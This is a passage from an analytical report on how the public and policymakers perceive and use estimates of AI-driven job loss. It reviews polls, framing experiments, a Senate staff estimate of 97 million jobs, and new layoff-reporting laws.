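By June 2026 the American pattern seems to have reversed. Reuters found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their household. The two surveys asked different questions, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks. Reuters noted that Democrats attract more college graduates, but worry hardly varied with education in the same poll, so education can't explain the 14-point gap. Party loyalty is a better explanation, because the Trump administration has allied itself with the large AI companies since the 2023 survey. Borwein and colleagues expected that this might change how each party's voters see AI.

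*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that disagreement among experts' models about which jobs are vulnerable also leaves public opinion about AI unsettled. That might help explain the 17% who didn't know, but it fits the 2026 polls less well, since in Pew's data Americans who expect fewer jobs now outnumber those who expect more by about fourteen to one.

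### Are people acting on these beliefs?

Some workers seem to be acting on the fear of losing their jobs. Makridis found that workers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job when they thought theirs was at least somewhat likely to disappear than when they didn't.

The most visible change is in what students choose to study. The National Student Clearinghouse compiles enrollment records from US colleges. Its *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information sciences fell by 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year ones in the year to spring 2026, while enrollment in health professions rose by 6–7%. The decline in computer science followed several years of growth.

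Enrollment records don't include students' reasons, so they can't show why computer science enrollment fell. Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's senior research director, pointed to both AI and a drop in international students, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The drop in international students probably matters most for graduate programs, where computer science enrollment fell by 14% in fall 2025. It doesn't explain the undergraduate decline well, because the number of international undergraduates across all subjects rose by 3.9% in spring 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse (2026).

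Some of the students missing from computer science may have moved to neighboring subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse found that students were staying in science and technology but choosing more applied, data-focused and health-related programs. A student who would once have studied computer science and now studies data analysis lowers computer science enrollment, but hasn't turned away from AI.

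Students may also be responding to the job market. Employment has fallen among young software developers, and hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to slow in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. A student who avoids computer science because recent graduates can't find work is reacting to a real problem, whether or not AI caused it. Researchers would have to ask students why they chose their subjects to separate this motive from fear of AI.

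It is also unclear whether the students who switched were too worried. Those who started a four-year degree in fall 2025 will graduate in 2029. They will have chosen well if AI can do most junior programming by then. Otherwise, several years of shrinking classes could leave employers short of programmers.

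## What changes when people are told that jobs will be lost, created or balanced?

Messages about jobs and automation or AI tend to shift people's expectations a little but rarely change which policies they want. Economists and political scientists have tested such messages in more than a dozen information experiments. They randomly choose who reads a message, then ask everyone the same questions and compare the groups' answers. Most of the experiments use emphasis frames, such as jobs lost against jobs created.

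### News that total employment is holding up

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested a reassuring message in February and March 2019. Melanie Arntz had earlier worked on the estimate that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation. They surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one. More than half of those who read no message expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and about 10% expected them to lower it.

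One group read that new digital technologies don't necessarily reduce employment, because they can make a firm more competitive and lead it to hire. The text cited a 2018 study by the economists Graetz and Michaels, which found that hours worked had not fallen as robot use grew in 17 advanced economies. Another group read that the effects were unequal and that, according to the same study, better-qualified workers had displaced less-qualified ones.

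The first message lowered concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. If 55% of people had expected higher unemployment and answers followed a bell curve, this would lower the share to roughly 49%. The drop is similar in size to the gap in concern between Americans who trust their government and those who don't. Concern about losing one's own job fell so slightly that the change could be due to chance.

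The message about unequal effects changed very little. Almost 90% of people who read no message already agreed that automation would affect social groups unequally, so most readers learned nothing new.

Respondents also answered 15 questions about policies such as redistribution, help for the poor and support for the unemployed. On average, neither message changed their answers, but the reassuring message moved some groups in opposite directions. Before showing any message, the researchers asked whether technology would make human work more or less valuable. Optimists wanted less government help after reading that employment was holding up, people with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists didn't change their minds.

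Arntz and colleagues suggest that reassurance makes help seem less necessary, but may also persuade people that the problem is small enough for a government to handle. They describe this as speculation, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the 0.15 result because optimists were a minority of the sample.

### Did the message correct anyone's beliefs?

Arntz and colleagues present their experiment as a test of whether scientific evidence can correct an overly negative view of automation. The message reassured people, but it is much harder to show that it corrected their view, because the evidence was about the past and the survey questions were about the future.

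The robot study came out four years before ChatGPT, but the survey's definition of digitalization included AI. A respondent could accept that robots had not reduced working hours in 17 countries and still reasonably expect AI to raise unemployment. Arntz and colleagues recognized this problem and worded the message cautiously. They write that the effects of tools such as ChatGPT remain largely unknown. They also cite a few studies that found automation reduced employment, though most of the research they reviewed found no effect or a small gain.

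The US unemployment rate is still 4%, so the message that made people less worried about total unemployment in 2019 has been accurate so far.

The message has held up less well on who is at risk. It made readers less worried about skilled workers, whom it hadn't mentioned, and didn't change their concern about unskilled workers. That was a fair inference from the study of robots, which found that robots had reduced the share of low-skilled workers in employment. But ratings of occupations have since shown that exposure to generative AI tends to rise with pay. The best evidence of harm concerns young people in jobs such as software development, so skilled workers now have more reason to worry.

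The evidence that people were too worried to begin with is also weaker than it looks. Slightly more than a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job to automation within five years. The researchers compare this with estimates of the share of workers at high risk, such as the OECD's 14%, and conclude that people overestimate the danger. But a person can be somewhat concerned about a risk of one in twenty. When asked what share of their own tasks machines could take over within ten years, well under 10% of respondents answered 70% or more, which matches the estimates.

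Showing that someone is mistaken is easier when the question has a known answer. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked Americans, Germans and Italians how many industrial robots their country had for every 1,000 workers. Only about 12% came within five robots of the right number, and most guessed too high. Telling them the true number would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't settle whether they were wrong to expect fewer jobs.

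### Costs, vague benefits and exact benefits

A message about net employment combines job losses and gains into one result. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) compared how readers respond to losses alone and to losses and gains together. In March 2022 they surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing new computer-based technology, then rated how fair the decision was on a scale from 1 to 5.

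| Version | What readers saw | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Costs only | A news story in which a worker of 20 years' service predicts up to 150 job losses and lower wages for the rest | 3.23 |
| Vague trade-offs | Some jobs gained, others lost, and prices that could fall | 3.68 |
| Trade-offs in numbers | Four tables with randomly varied figures for jobs, wages and prices | 3.37 |

The vague version made automation seem fairest, probably because readers imagined more generous amounts than the tables showed. In the average table, the firm started with 200 high-skilled and 200 low-skilled workers, then added 67 high-skilled workers and cut 100 low-skilled ones. High-skilled pay rose from $100,000 to $138,000, low-skilled pay fell from $30,000 to $22,500, and prices fell by about 21%.

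Taking those averages together, the firm's average salary would rise from $65,000 to about $106,500:

(267 × $138,000 + 100 × $22,500) ÷ 367 ≈ $106,500.

A headline about average pay would make this sound like good news for the staff, even though half of the low-skilled workers would have lost their jobs and the rest would have lost a quarter of their pay.

Journalists often use the vague version when they write that AI will create some jobs and destroy others. The sentence seems balanced, but it leaves each reader to guess whether AI will create more jobs than it destroys. The experiment can't show that the vague version misled readers, because the firm was invented and there was no true net change in jobs to compare with their guesses.

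People reacted most strongly to prices, which headline job totals leave out. When the technology halved the price of the product, the average fairness rating was 3.52, compared with 3.19 when the price stayed the same. Respondents also disliked wage cuts more than they liked raises.

Every group read about a firm that was automating, so there is no way to tell whether the costs-only story lowered opinions or the other versions raised them. The costs-only story also quoted an employee who called the change "devastating", which could explain some of the difference. Finally, the question was about one firm's behavior, and someone can think a decision fair and still fear for their own job.

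None of this affected what people wanted governments to do. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, including a basic income, job guarantees and a tax on automation, and the three groups gave much the same answers. All three liked retraining most and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration least.

News stories with a stronger slant don't seem to have much more effect. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 people in Germany a mock newspaper article about factory robots that work alongside people. Each article was either positive or negative and covered job security, safety or workers' autonomy. Readers noticed the slant easily and rated the articles very differently. But on a 100-point scale, their ratings of such robots differed by only about 6 points for risk,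 3 points for overall value and 2 points for benefits. The topic made little difference overall, though only about a third of the participants read about job security. Factory robots are also very different from AI that does office work.

### Does a closer date frighten people more?

Perhaps messages about AI have small effects because job losses seem far off. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Some participants got no forecast. The others read that experts expected AI to become able to replace people in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

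Forecasts with closer dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss than forecasts with later dates. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecasts, they found that reading one modestly raised concern about unemployment caused by technology. It didn't change support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, when each forecast was considered separately, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a distant date more believable. That is a reasonable guess, since readers have no reason to fear a forecast they don't believe, but they didn't test how credible each date seemed. The pattern could also be chance. To show that the 2060 forecast was more frightening than the 2026 one, those two groups would have to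 differ significantly from each other, and it isn't enough that only one of them differs significantly from the control group.

Menon and Zhang's experiment is good evidence that a date doesn't cause panic, but it could easily have missed a small effect. Arntz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that researchers need at least 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang had about 610 in each group.

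The study doesn't support the headline on the university's article, that people don't worry about losing jobs to AI. Menon and Zhang measured whether a short text changed how worried people were. A text can leave worry unchanged because readers were already worried, and in the polls most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The people who ignored the 2026 date were right about jobs, whatever their reasons. As of December 2026, AI can do far more than it could when they answered, but the widespread job losses in the forecast haven't happened.

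### Speeches by a politician

Battiston and colleagues provide the clearest exception to the finding that policy views do not change. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups each read a different statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined both sets of predictions and promises. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

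Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and could give reasons. They could also choose from three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table gives the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted intervention (control: 64%) | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition (control: 45%) |
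|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement had more than twice as much effect on demand for intervention as the optimistic one. The balanced statement also raised demand, by 4 points. If good and bad news counted equally, the increase should have been around 2 points, about halfway between the effects of the other two statements. Bad news may weigh more heavily with readers, or uncertainty may itself seem a good reason for governments to act. A newspaper that gives equal space to jobs lost and jobs created could therefore still make its readers more worried.

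The demand for intervention didn't lead to a clear choice of policy. Reading any of the three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Since even the optimistic statement did this, the rise probably comes from being reminded of the subject and has little to do with the predictions. Support for more specific policies varied somewhat by statement. Readers of the pessimistic statement supported taxing robots more than readers of the optimistic one did, and the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by more than 3 points.

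People mostly moved away from their earlier beliefs. Battiston and colleagues asked people's opinions on AI and jobs before giving them the statements. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. But in the 2019 experiment, reassurance reduced demand for policies among optimists and had no effect on pessimists. One team asked a yes-or-no question about intervening and the other asked 15 questions about particular policies. The smaller study also had few optimists, so the larger one deserves more weight.

 

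The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. As in the 2019 experiment, a general message about the economy mainly changed views of the economy.

### Trust in democracy

Messages about jobs may also affect how people feel about politics. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced jobs were less satisfied with democracy, and less politically engaged with technology, than people who thought it created them. This held after the researchers adjusted for political views and social background.

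The survey of Europeans dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only 0.16 above the midpoint, although ScienceBlog calls it well above. Europeans were therefore leaning toward pessimism at most. People who are unhappy with their government may also be more pessimistic about everything else, including AI.

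To find out whether the belief causes the distrust, the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. One group read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and the other read about the reverse. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development. A preprint of the same paper reported similar results from an earlier experiment with 400 Americans, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke.

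The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the abstract gives only its direction and ScienceBlog calls it "very large" without giving a number. Its importance also depends on what participants were rating. If they were judging how much the imagined future would damage their trust, a very large difference is unsurprising, since almost anyone would think worse of a government that presided over mass job losses. A lasting fall in their current trust would be far more serious.

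The comparison also has no neutral group, at least as the abstract describes it. The gap could mean that the job-loss scenario lowered trust, that the job-creation scenario raised it, or both. The title's claim that pessimism "reduces" legitimacy is right only if the job-loss scenario lowered trust.

The results on engagement point the opposite way from those of Battiston and colleagues, who found that optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition and that the pessimistic one made no significant difference. One possible explanation is that the politician in their pessimistic statement promised to protect workers, which gave readers something to support. A bare prediction that jobs will disappear may leave people feeling that politics is pointless. Nobody has tested this by comparing the same scenario with and without a remedy.

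The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* quotes Granulo's suggestion that communicators emphasize people's ability to shape AI's effect on work through democratic choices. This may be good advice, but his experiments compared messages about job losses with messages about job gains and didn't test it. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't study the psychology behind the effect.

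### Why do policy preferences rarely move?

Earlier experiments mostly had the same results as those of Magistro and colleagues and of Menon and Zhang. Magistro and colleagues report in their review of the research that Zhang's previous American study found no rise in support for redistribution or related policies after people read about a simulated wave of automation. In an experiment by Ladreit (2022), reading about automation made people more likely to think firms were justified in automating and had no effect on support for redistribution. The working paper *AI labor politics* likewise concludes that AI has so far provoked no more political backlash than robots did.

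It would be a mistake to infer that fear of AI has no connection with politics. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed about 4,300 US workers and found that those who feared losing their job to robots or AI were more likely to favor higher taxes and government handouts, to hold populist attitudes and to intend to join a union. Suppose that a person whose fear is one standard deviation higher supports redistribution by 0.2 standard deviations more, and that the fear causes all of it. A message that shifts fear by 0.15 would then shift support by

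0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 standard deviations.

Detecting an effect that small takes an enormous survey. With the standard formula that Toshihiro Okubo and Alexander Wagner used to plan an experiment in Japan, each group would need

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 17,400 people.

That is more than the total sample of any experiment described here. The null results are good evidence that one short message hardly changes anyone's politics, but they can't rule out that years of alarming news have a larger effect, if the effects add up.

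Some experiments did change policy views, and several of them used a more personal message. Golin and Rauh told workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, which changed the levels of taxation and handouts they preferred. According to Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the task most central to their job. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

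A figure about a person's own job seems to matter more than a national one, so its accuracy is more important. Nobody has reliable probabilities of job loss by occupation. A bookkeeper who mistook Frey and Osborne's 98% for her chance of being laid off might change her mind about taxes as a result.

Emotional language may also matter. In Britain, Jeffrey (2021) found that politicized rhetoric about automation made people more likely to consider the resulting inequality unfair, which raised their support for redistribution. A simulated wave of automation without the rhetoric didn't. Magistro and colleagues also changed judgments of fairness but saw no effect on policy preferences. However, they asked whether a firm had acted fairly, while Jeffrey asked whether the inequality was fair, which seems more closely tied to wanting redistribution.

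Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) found a different exception. After reading about jobs lost to automation, survey respondents wanted more protection from imports but not more social transfers. Reading about jobs lost to trade had the same effect, but more strongly. Limiting imports would do little for a worker whose employer has automated her job, so a message can raise support for a policy that doesn't address the problem it describes.

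Policy views can change even when fear doesn't. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk and gave them a more positive view of the technology, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. The usual assumption that people want protection only when they feel threatened themselves doesn't explain this result. Perhaps they concluded that AI would be good for them and bad for others, or that a richer economy could afford more generous support.

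The exception found by Battiston and colleagues is easier to explain. Participants had just read a politician's promise to act when they were asked whether politicians should intervene at all, so some may simply have been agreeing with the speech. The groups were also large enough, at 2,650 people or more, to detect small changes that Menon and Zhang would have missed.

People who start with different theories of AI may draw opposite conclusions from the same news. Borwein and colleagues distinguish Substituters, who see AI as replacing workers, from Complementers. A message about job losses could push Substituters toward a robot tax and Complementers toward training, and a researcher who looked only at average support for each policy would see very little effect.

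### Do the effects last, and do people act on them?

Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. The groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or for any specific policy. Arntz and colleagues returned to their American participants after four weeks, and 2,225 answered. Those who had read that employment was holding up hadn't gone back to their earlier views, but something else may have influenced the control group in the meantime, and the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

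These follow-ups could understate or overstate the effect of real news. The effect of a single text fades, but newspapers repeat their headlines. Readers also see competing headlines, which may cancel each other out.

People's stated intentions predict their actions even less well. In the petition experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign, and around 3% signed on the website. Signing meant following a link at the end of the survey, which probably deterred some people. Arntz and colleagues asked participants to decide in advance how much of a possible $1,000 lottery prize they would give to charities, including ones that feed the poor or teach digital skills. The message that reassured them about unemployment did not significantly change their donations or their willingness to retrain or change occupation.

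Employers who learn more about automation don't seem to act on it quickly either. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave white-collar employers information about automation. The employers revised their beliefs and their plans to adopt AI, but not their hiring plans. The researchers also found no effect on whether the firms posted vacancies between April and August 2025. Their estimate ranged from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50, which makes a large change unlikely. But five months is a short time to reorganize an office, and a firm that has just decided to adopt AI may not yet know how many people it needs.

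Two registered trials could fill some of the gaps, though neither has posted results. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos: one about technology that replaces workers, one about technology that makes them more productive, or one on an unrelated economic idea. The neutral third video should let them tell whether pessimism lowers people's expectations or optimism raises them, which Granulo and colleagues' comparison couldn't show.

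The Japanese trial is the closest test yet of the effect of a typical headline figure. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (2026), by Okubo and Wagner, describes a plan to ask about 9,000 people how many of every 100 workers in Japan have jobs highly exposed to AI. Half of them will then see a published estimate from an international organization. The researchers will measure support for redistribution immediately afterwards and again in early 2027. With 4,500 people in each group, they expect to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

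Because participants give their own number first, the trial can show how far each person moves toward the published one. Whether that movement counts as a correction will depend on the published estimate. If it resembles the figures from the International Monetary Fund, which defines half of all occupations as exposed, someone who moves from 20 to 50 will have learned the Fund's threshold for exposure but not how many jobs will be lost.

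## How do policymakers read and use these figures?

Politicians quote headline figures about AI and jobs in reports, speeches and press releases, usually to support a measure they want. In the United States, they have used these figures to argue for a shorter working week and for laws requiring employers to report AI layoffs. Lawmakers also complain that the available numbers are poor, and some states have begun to collect their own.

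### Nearly 100 million jobs

In October 2025, staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate appears in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a minority staff report from the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions (HELP), where Sanders is the most senior minority member.

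The staff began with 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET, the Labor Department database behind most exposure scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether AI or automated machines could do each task within ten years. It could answer no, yes with a person involved, partly, or fully. The staff gave core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones and combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. They then converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people employed in 2023.

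Suppose an occupation has 300,000 workers, two core tasks and two supplementary ones, and the model thinks machines could fully do one core task and none of the others. The score is

2 ÷ (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 1/3.

With the simplest conversion, the staff would count 100,000 jobs as lost, even though every worker would still have three tasks to do. The staff don't explain the conversion they used, but it turned exposure into displacement, a step that the exposure studies described earlier avoided.

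The method also has no cutoff, so an occupation adds to the total even if machines could do only a small part of its work. Registered nurses scored 40%, so the report counted 1.3 million nursing jobs as lost. The report lists the 20 occupations with the largest losses, and about a fifth of the 32 million jobs on that list are in occupations that scored below 50%.

The list probably contains a counting error as well. It shows 1,574,601 home health aides replaced, or 40%, and 973,098 personal care aides, or 25%. Dividing each number by its percentage gives almost the same workforce:

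1,574,601 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 3.9 million, and 973,098 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 3.9 million.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one employment figure for these two occupations combined, so the staff seem to have used it twice. That would inflate the total of 97 million by 1 to 1.6 million jobs, a small share but more than the report's estimate for truck drivers.

The 97 million total equals about 59% of everyone in work in the United States in October 2026. Spread over ten years, it would mean 9.7 million lost jobs a year, roughly four times the recent rate at which American workers have been displaced for any reason. It is also a gross figure, which leaves out new jobs. The staff argue that AI might do those too, and they cite research finding that automation destroyed more jobs than it created between 1987 and 2016. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't make the 97 million a reliable estimate.

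The staff admit that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and describe the figure as one possible future, in which companies decide to push ahead aggressively with AI. They give no probability for that condition. The caveat appears in the report's summary but not in its subtitle, which states that AI and automation "could destroy" nearly 100 million jobs in a decade. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, opens with the same number and omits the condition.

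### Figures the staff borrowed

The staff supported their estimate with figures from other sources, several of which changed meaning on the way into the report.

| Figure | What the source measured | What the staff wrote |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, 46% | Jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed, counting software nobody had built yet | Jobs that could have more than half of their tasks "impacted" by future models |
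| World Economic Forum, 40% | Surveyed employers that expected to cut staff where AI can automate tasks | Corporations that plan to downsize because of AI |
| Goldman Sachs, 300 million | Work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs that AI could do | Full-time jobs lost worldwide |
| Dario Amodei, 10–20% | Unemployment that AI could cause within one to five years | The same, as a warning in one passage and a prediction in another |

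The staff reported the OpenAI figure fairly, but it is the highest of the study's three results. The 49% figure in the 2023 version was also the highest.

The Goldman Sachs figure changed most. The bank wrote that AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation". The staff quoted only "300 million full-time jobs to automation" and put "worldwide loss of" in front of it. The quoted words are accurate, but the sentence now describes job losses instead of exposure.

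The staff dropped the condition "where AI can automate tasks" from the Forum's figure, as the CNN headline had. They also left out the same employers' plans to train their workers and the Forum's forecast of a net gain in jobs. An opponent of Sanders could have quoted the net gain just as misleadingly, since AI accounts for very little of it.

The staff also attribute to the United Nations an estimate that up to a third of jobs in advanced countries are at risk of automation. This figure probably comes from the International Monetary Fund, which classed 60% of those jobs as exposed to AI and thought about half of the exposed jobs could benefit from it. The other exposed jobs make up close to a third of the total. When the Senate staff cited the figure, readers had no way to see how the Fund had defined exposure.

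### One forecast, two parties

Amodei's forecast appealed to politicians in both parties. The Republican senator Josh Hawley cited the same unemployment range to support a bill on reporting AI layoffs, which he introduced with the Democrat Mark Warner in November 2025. Hawley said that "experts project" AI could push unemployment to 10–20% in the next five years (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

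The forecast came from one chief executive, Amodei, and Hawley named no one else. Amodei's range ran from May 2026 to May 2030, but someone who reads Hawley's quotation in a December 2026 article could easily count five years from the article's date and expect the rise by the end of 2031.

### Did the figures cause the policies?

A citation shows that a figure was useful in an argument, but not that it caused the policy. Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour working week in March 2024, a year and a half before his staff asked an AI model about job losses. The 2025 report recommends the same shorter week, along with a tax on robots, stronger unions, profit sharing and a ban on share buybacks. Much of its argument for these policies is based on wages and profits since 1973. If the estimate had been 10 million jobs, Sanders would probably have proposed the same policies.

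The documents described here contain no evidence that would show whether a figure changed anyone's mind, such as early drafts, interviews with staff, or an experiment in which only some lawmakers saw the number. The figures may still have had an effect, for example by helping to get an existing proposal onto the agenda.

A figure can also be written into policy as a trigger. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced a bill that would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, compared with up to 26 now, once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). In a labor force of about 170 million, reaching that rate would mean about 7.7 million more unemployed people than today.

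This use of a total doesn't require an accurate AI forecast, because the trigger is a measured rate, but the harm has to show up in that rate. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast a rate of 6% under rapid AI progress, which would fall short of the threshold. Wyden's case for the bill rested partly on public fear. He said that Americans "feel the looming fear of AI job losses" and that Congress should help the country prepare.

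Some politicians start from occupations instead of totals. In August 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, warned that AI threatened administrative jobs, and women hold about 84% of those jobs in her state (LaMantia, 2026, *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*). A warning about specific occupations is more informative than a national total for a secretary or for a college planning its courses. Hochul wanted to train workers to use AI or to move into fields such as healthcare, and she had asked a commission for recommendations.

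LaMantia cited state projections that office and administrative jobs would decline by 7,100, or 0.6%, a year through 2034 statewide, but grow by 0.3% a year through 2032 on Long Island. LaMantia described the 7,100 as job openings, but it is 0.6% of about 1.2 million, which looks like the number of people doing such work. Over ten years the statewide decline would be about 71,000 jobs, from all causes and not just AI. The difference between the two projections may partly reflect their dates, so it is weak evidence that Long Island's office workers are safer.

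Figures can also reassure lawmakers. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the labor researcher Liya Palagashvili testified that "early evidence does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). That is a fair summary of the evidence, including the qualifiers "early" and "yet". Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organization in Indianapolis, went further, telling senators that widespread unemployment was not the greatest long-term risk. He worried more about people losing the junior jobs in which they gain experience. Steady employment totals can't establish his long-term claim, but the evidence on young workers gives some support to his worry about junior jobs.

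### Are officials swayed by wording?

Experiments suggest that politicians handle numbers no better than the public, even though they do it for a living. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared how more than 300 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel responded to decision problems with how other citizens did. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the problem described gains or losses. They were also more inclined than other citizens to stick with a failing investment and with whatever the problem presented as the status quo.

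Civil servants do no better on some tests. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found that wording in terms of gains or losses changed the choices of staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. In another test, staff who saw a table of results on minimum wages read it less accurately than staff who saw the same numbers presented as results for a skin cream, and their errors tended to fit their political views. Letting staff discuss a problem with colleagues reduced some of the biases.

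The minimum-wage result seems more relevant to AI than the result on gains and losses. An official who already wants to restrain technology companies may read "exposed" as "lost" without noticing, while one who favors them may remember only the net gain. These experiments used invented choices and none concerned AI, so this is an extrapolation. Officials also have advisers, opponents and time to think, which could correct a mistake or entrench it.

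The best evidence on officials' views of AI comes from Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They surveyed elected officials in US counties, towns and cities, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Across both surveys, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community between 2025 and 2050, and 17% expected an increase. Like the public polls, the surveys didn't include a question about how many jobs would be lost or gained.

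Their views of AI as a whole worsened within a year. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be good fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected it to be bad rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events in those 12 months.

| Policy | Local officials | Economists | Public |
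|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 76% | 72% | |
| Universal basic income | 24% | 37% | 48% |

Karger and colleagues surveyed the economists and members of the public about three years later. The question wording differed between the surveys, so small gaps mean little, but the officials' dislike of a basic income stands out. About 58% of them disagreed that it would be beneficial.

Democrats and Republicans in local government gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but disagreed about what to do. Changing what officials expect from AI may therefore do little to change which policies they support, as in most of the experiments on the public. Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not.

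### The checkbox nobody ticked

US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and several states have their own versions. New York has used its notices to ask about AI since March 2025. Employers indicate on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those that tick the box must name the technology.

The National Law Review reported that after about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation. According to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026), these companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI.

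The zero conflicts with the layoff announcements that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts. US employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025, and New York has about 6% of the country's jobs. If those cuts had been spread evenly, about 3,300 would have been in New York:

0.06 × 54,836 ≈ 3,300.

Cuts attributed to AI are concentrated in a few companies and states, and some are too small or too far in the future to need a notice, so New York's true share could have been much lower. But employers also have more reason to mention AI in an announcement, which reaches investors who may like hearing about automation, than on a government form, where doing so mainly creates legal and political risk. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

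A company that leaves the box unticked isn't necessarily being dishonest. Amazon's chief executive wrote in 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce "in the next few years". A company can believe that and still lay people off for other reasons this year. New York's zero is therefore poor evidence either that nobody has lost a job to AI or that employers are hiding something.

### New laws and bills

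Congress and other states are trying to get better answers. The table gives each measure's latest known status as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What employers would report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | In use since March 2025 | Whether technology or automation contributed to a mass layoff |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected with AI or other new technology |
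| California SB 951 | Signed; in force from July 2027 | Whether AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by legislators; unsigned in early September | Jobs and hours lost or gained through AI, and posts left empty |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | AI-related layoffs |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Before Congress | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |

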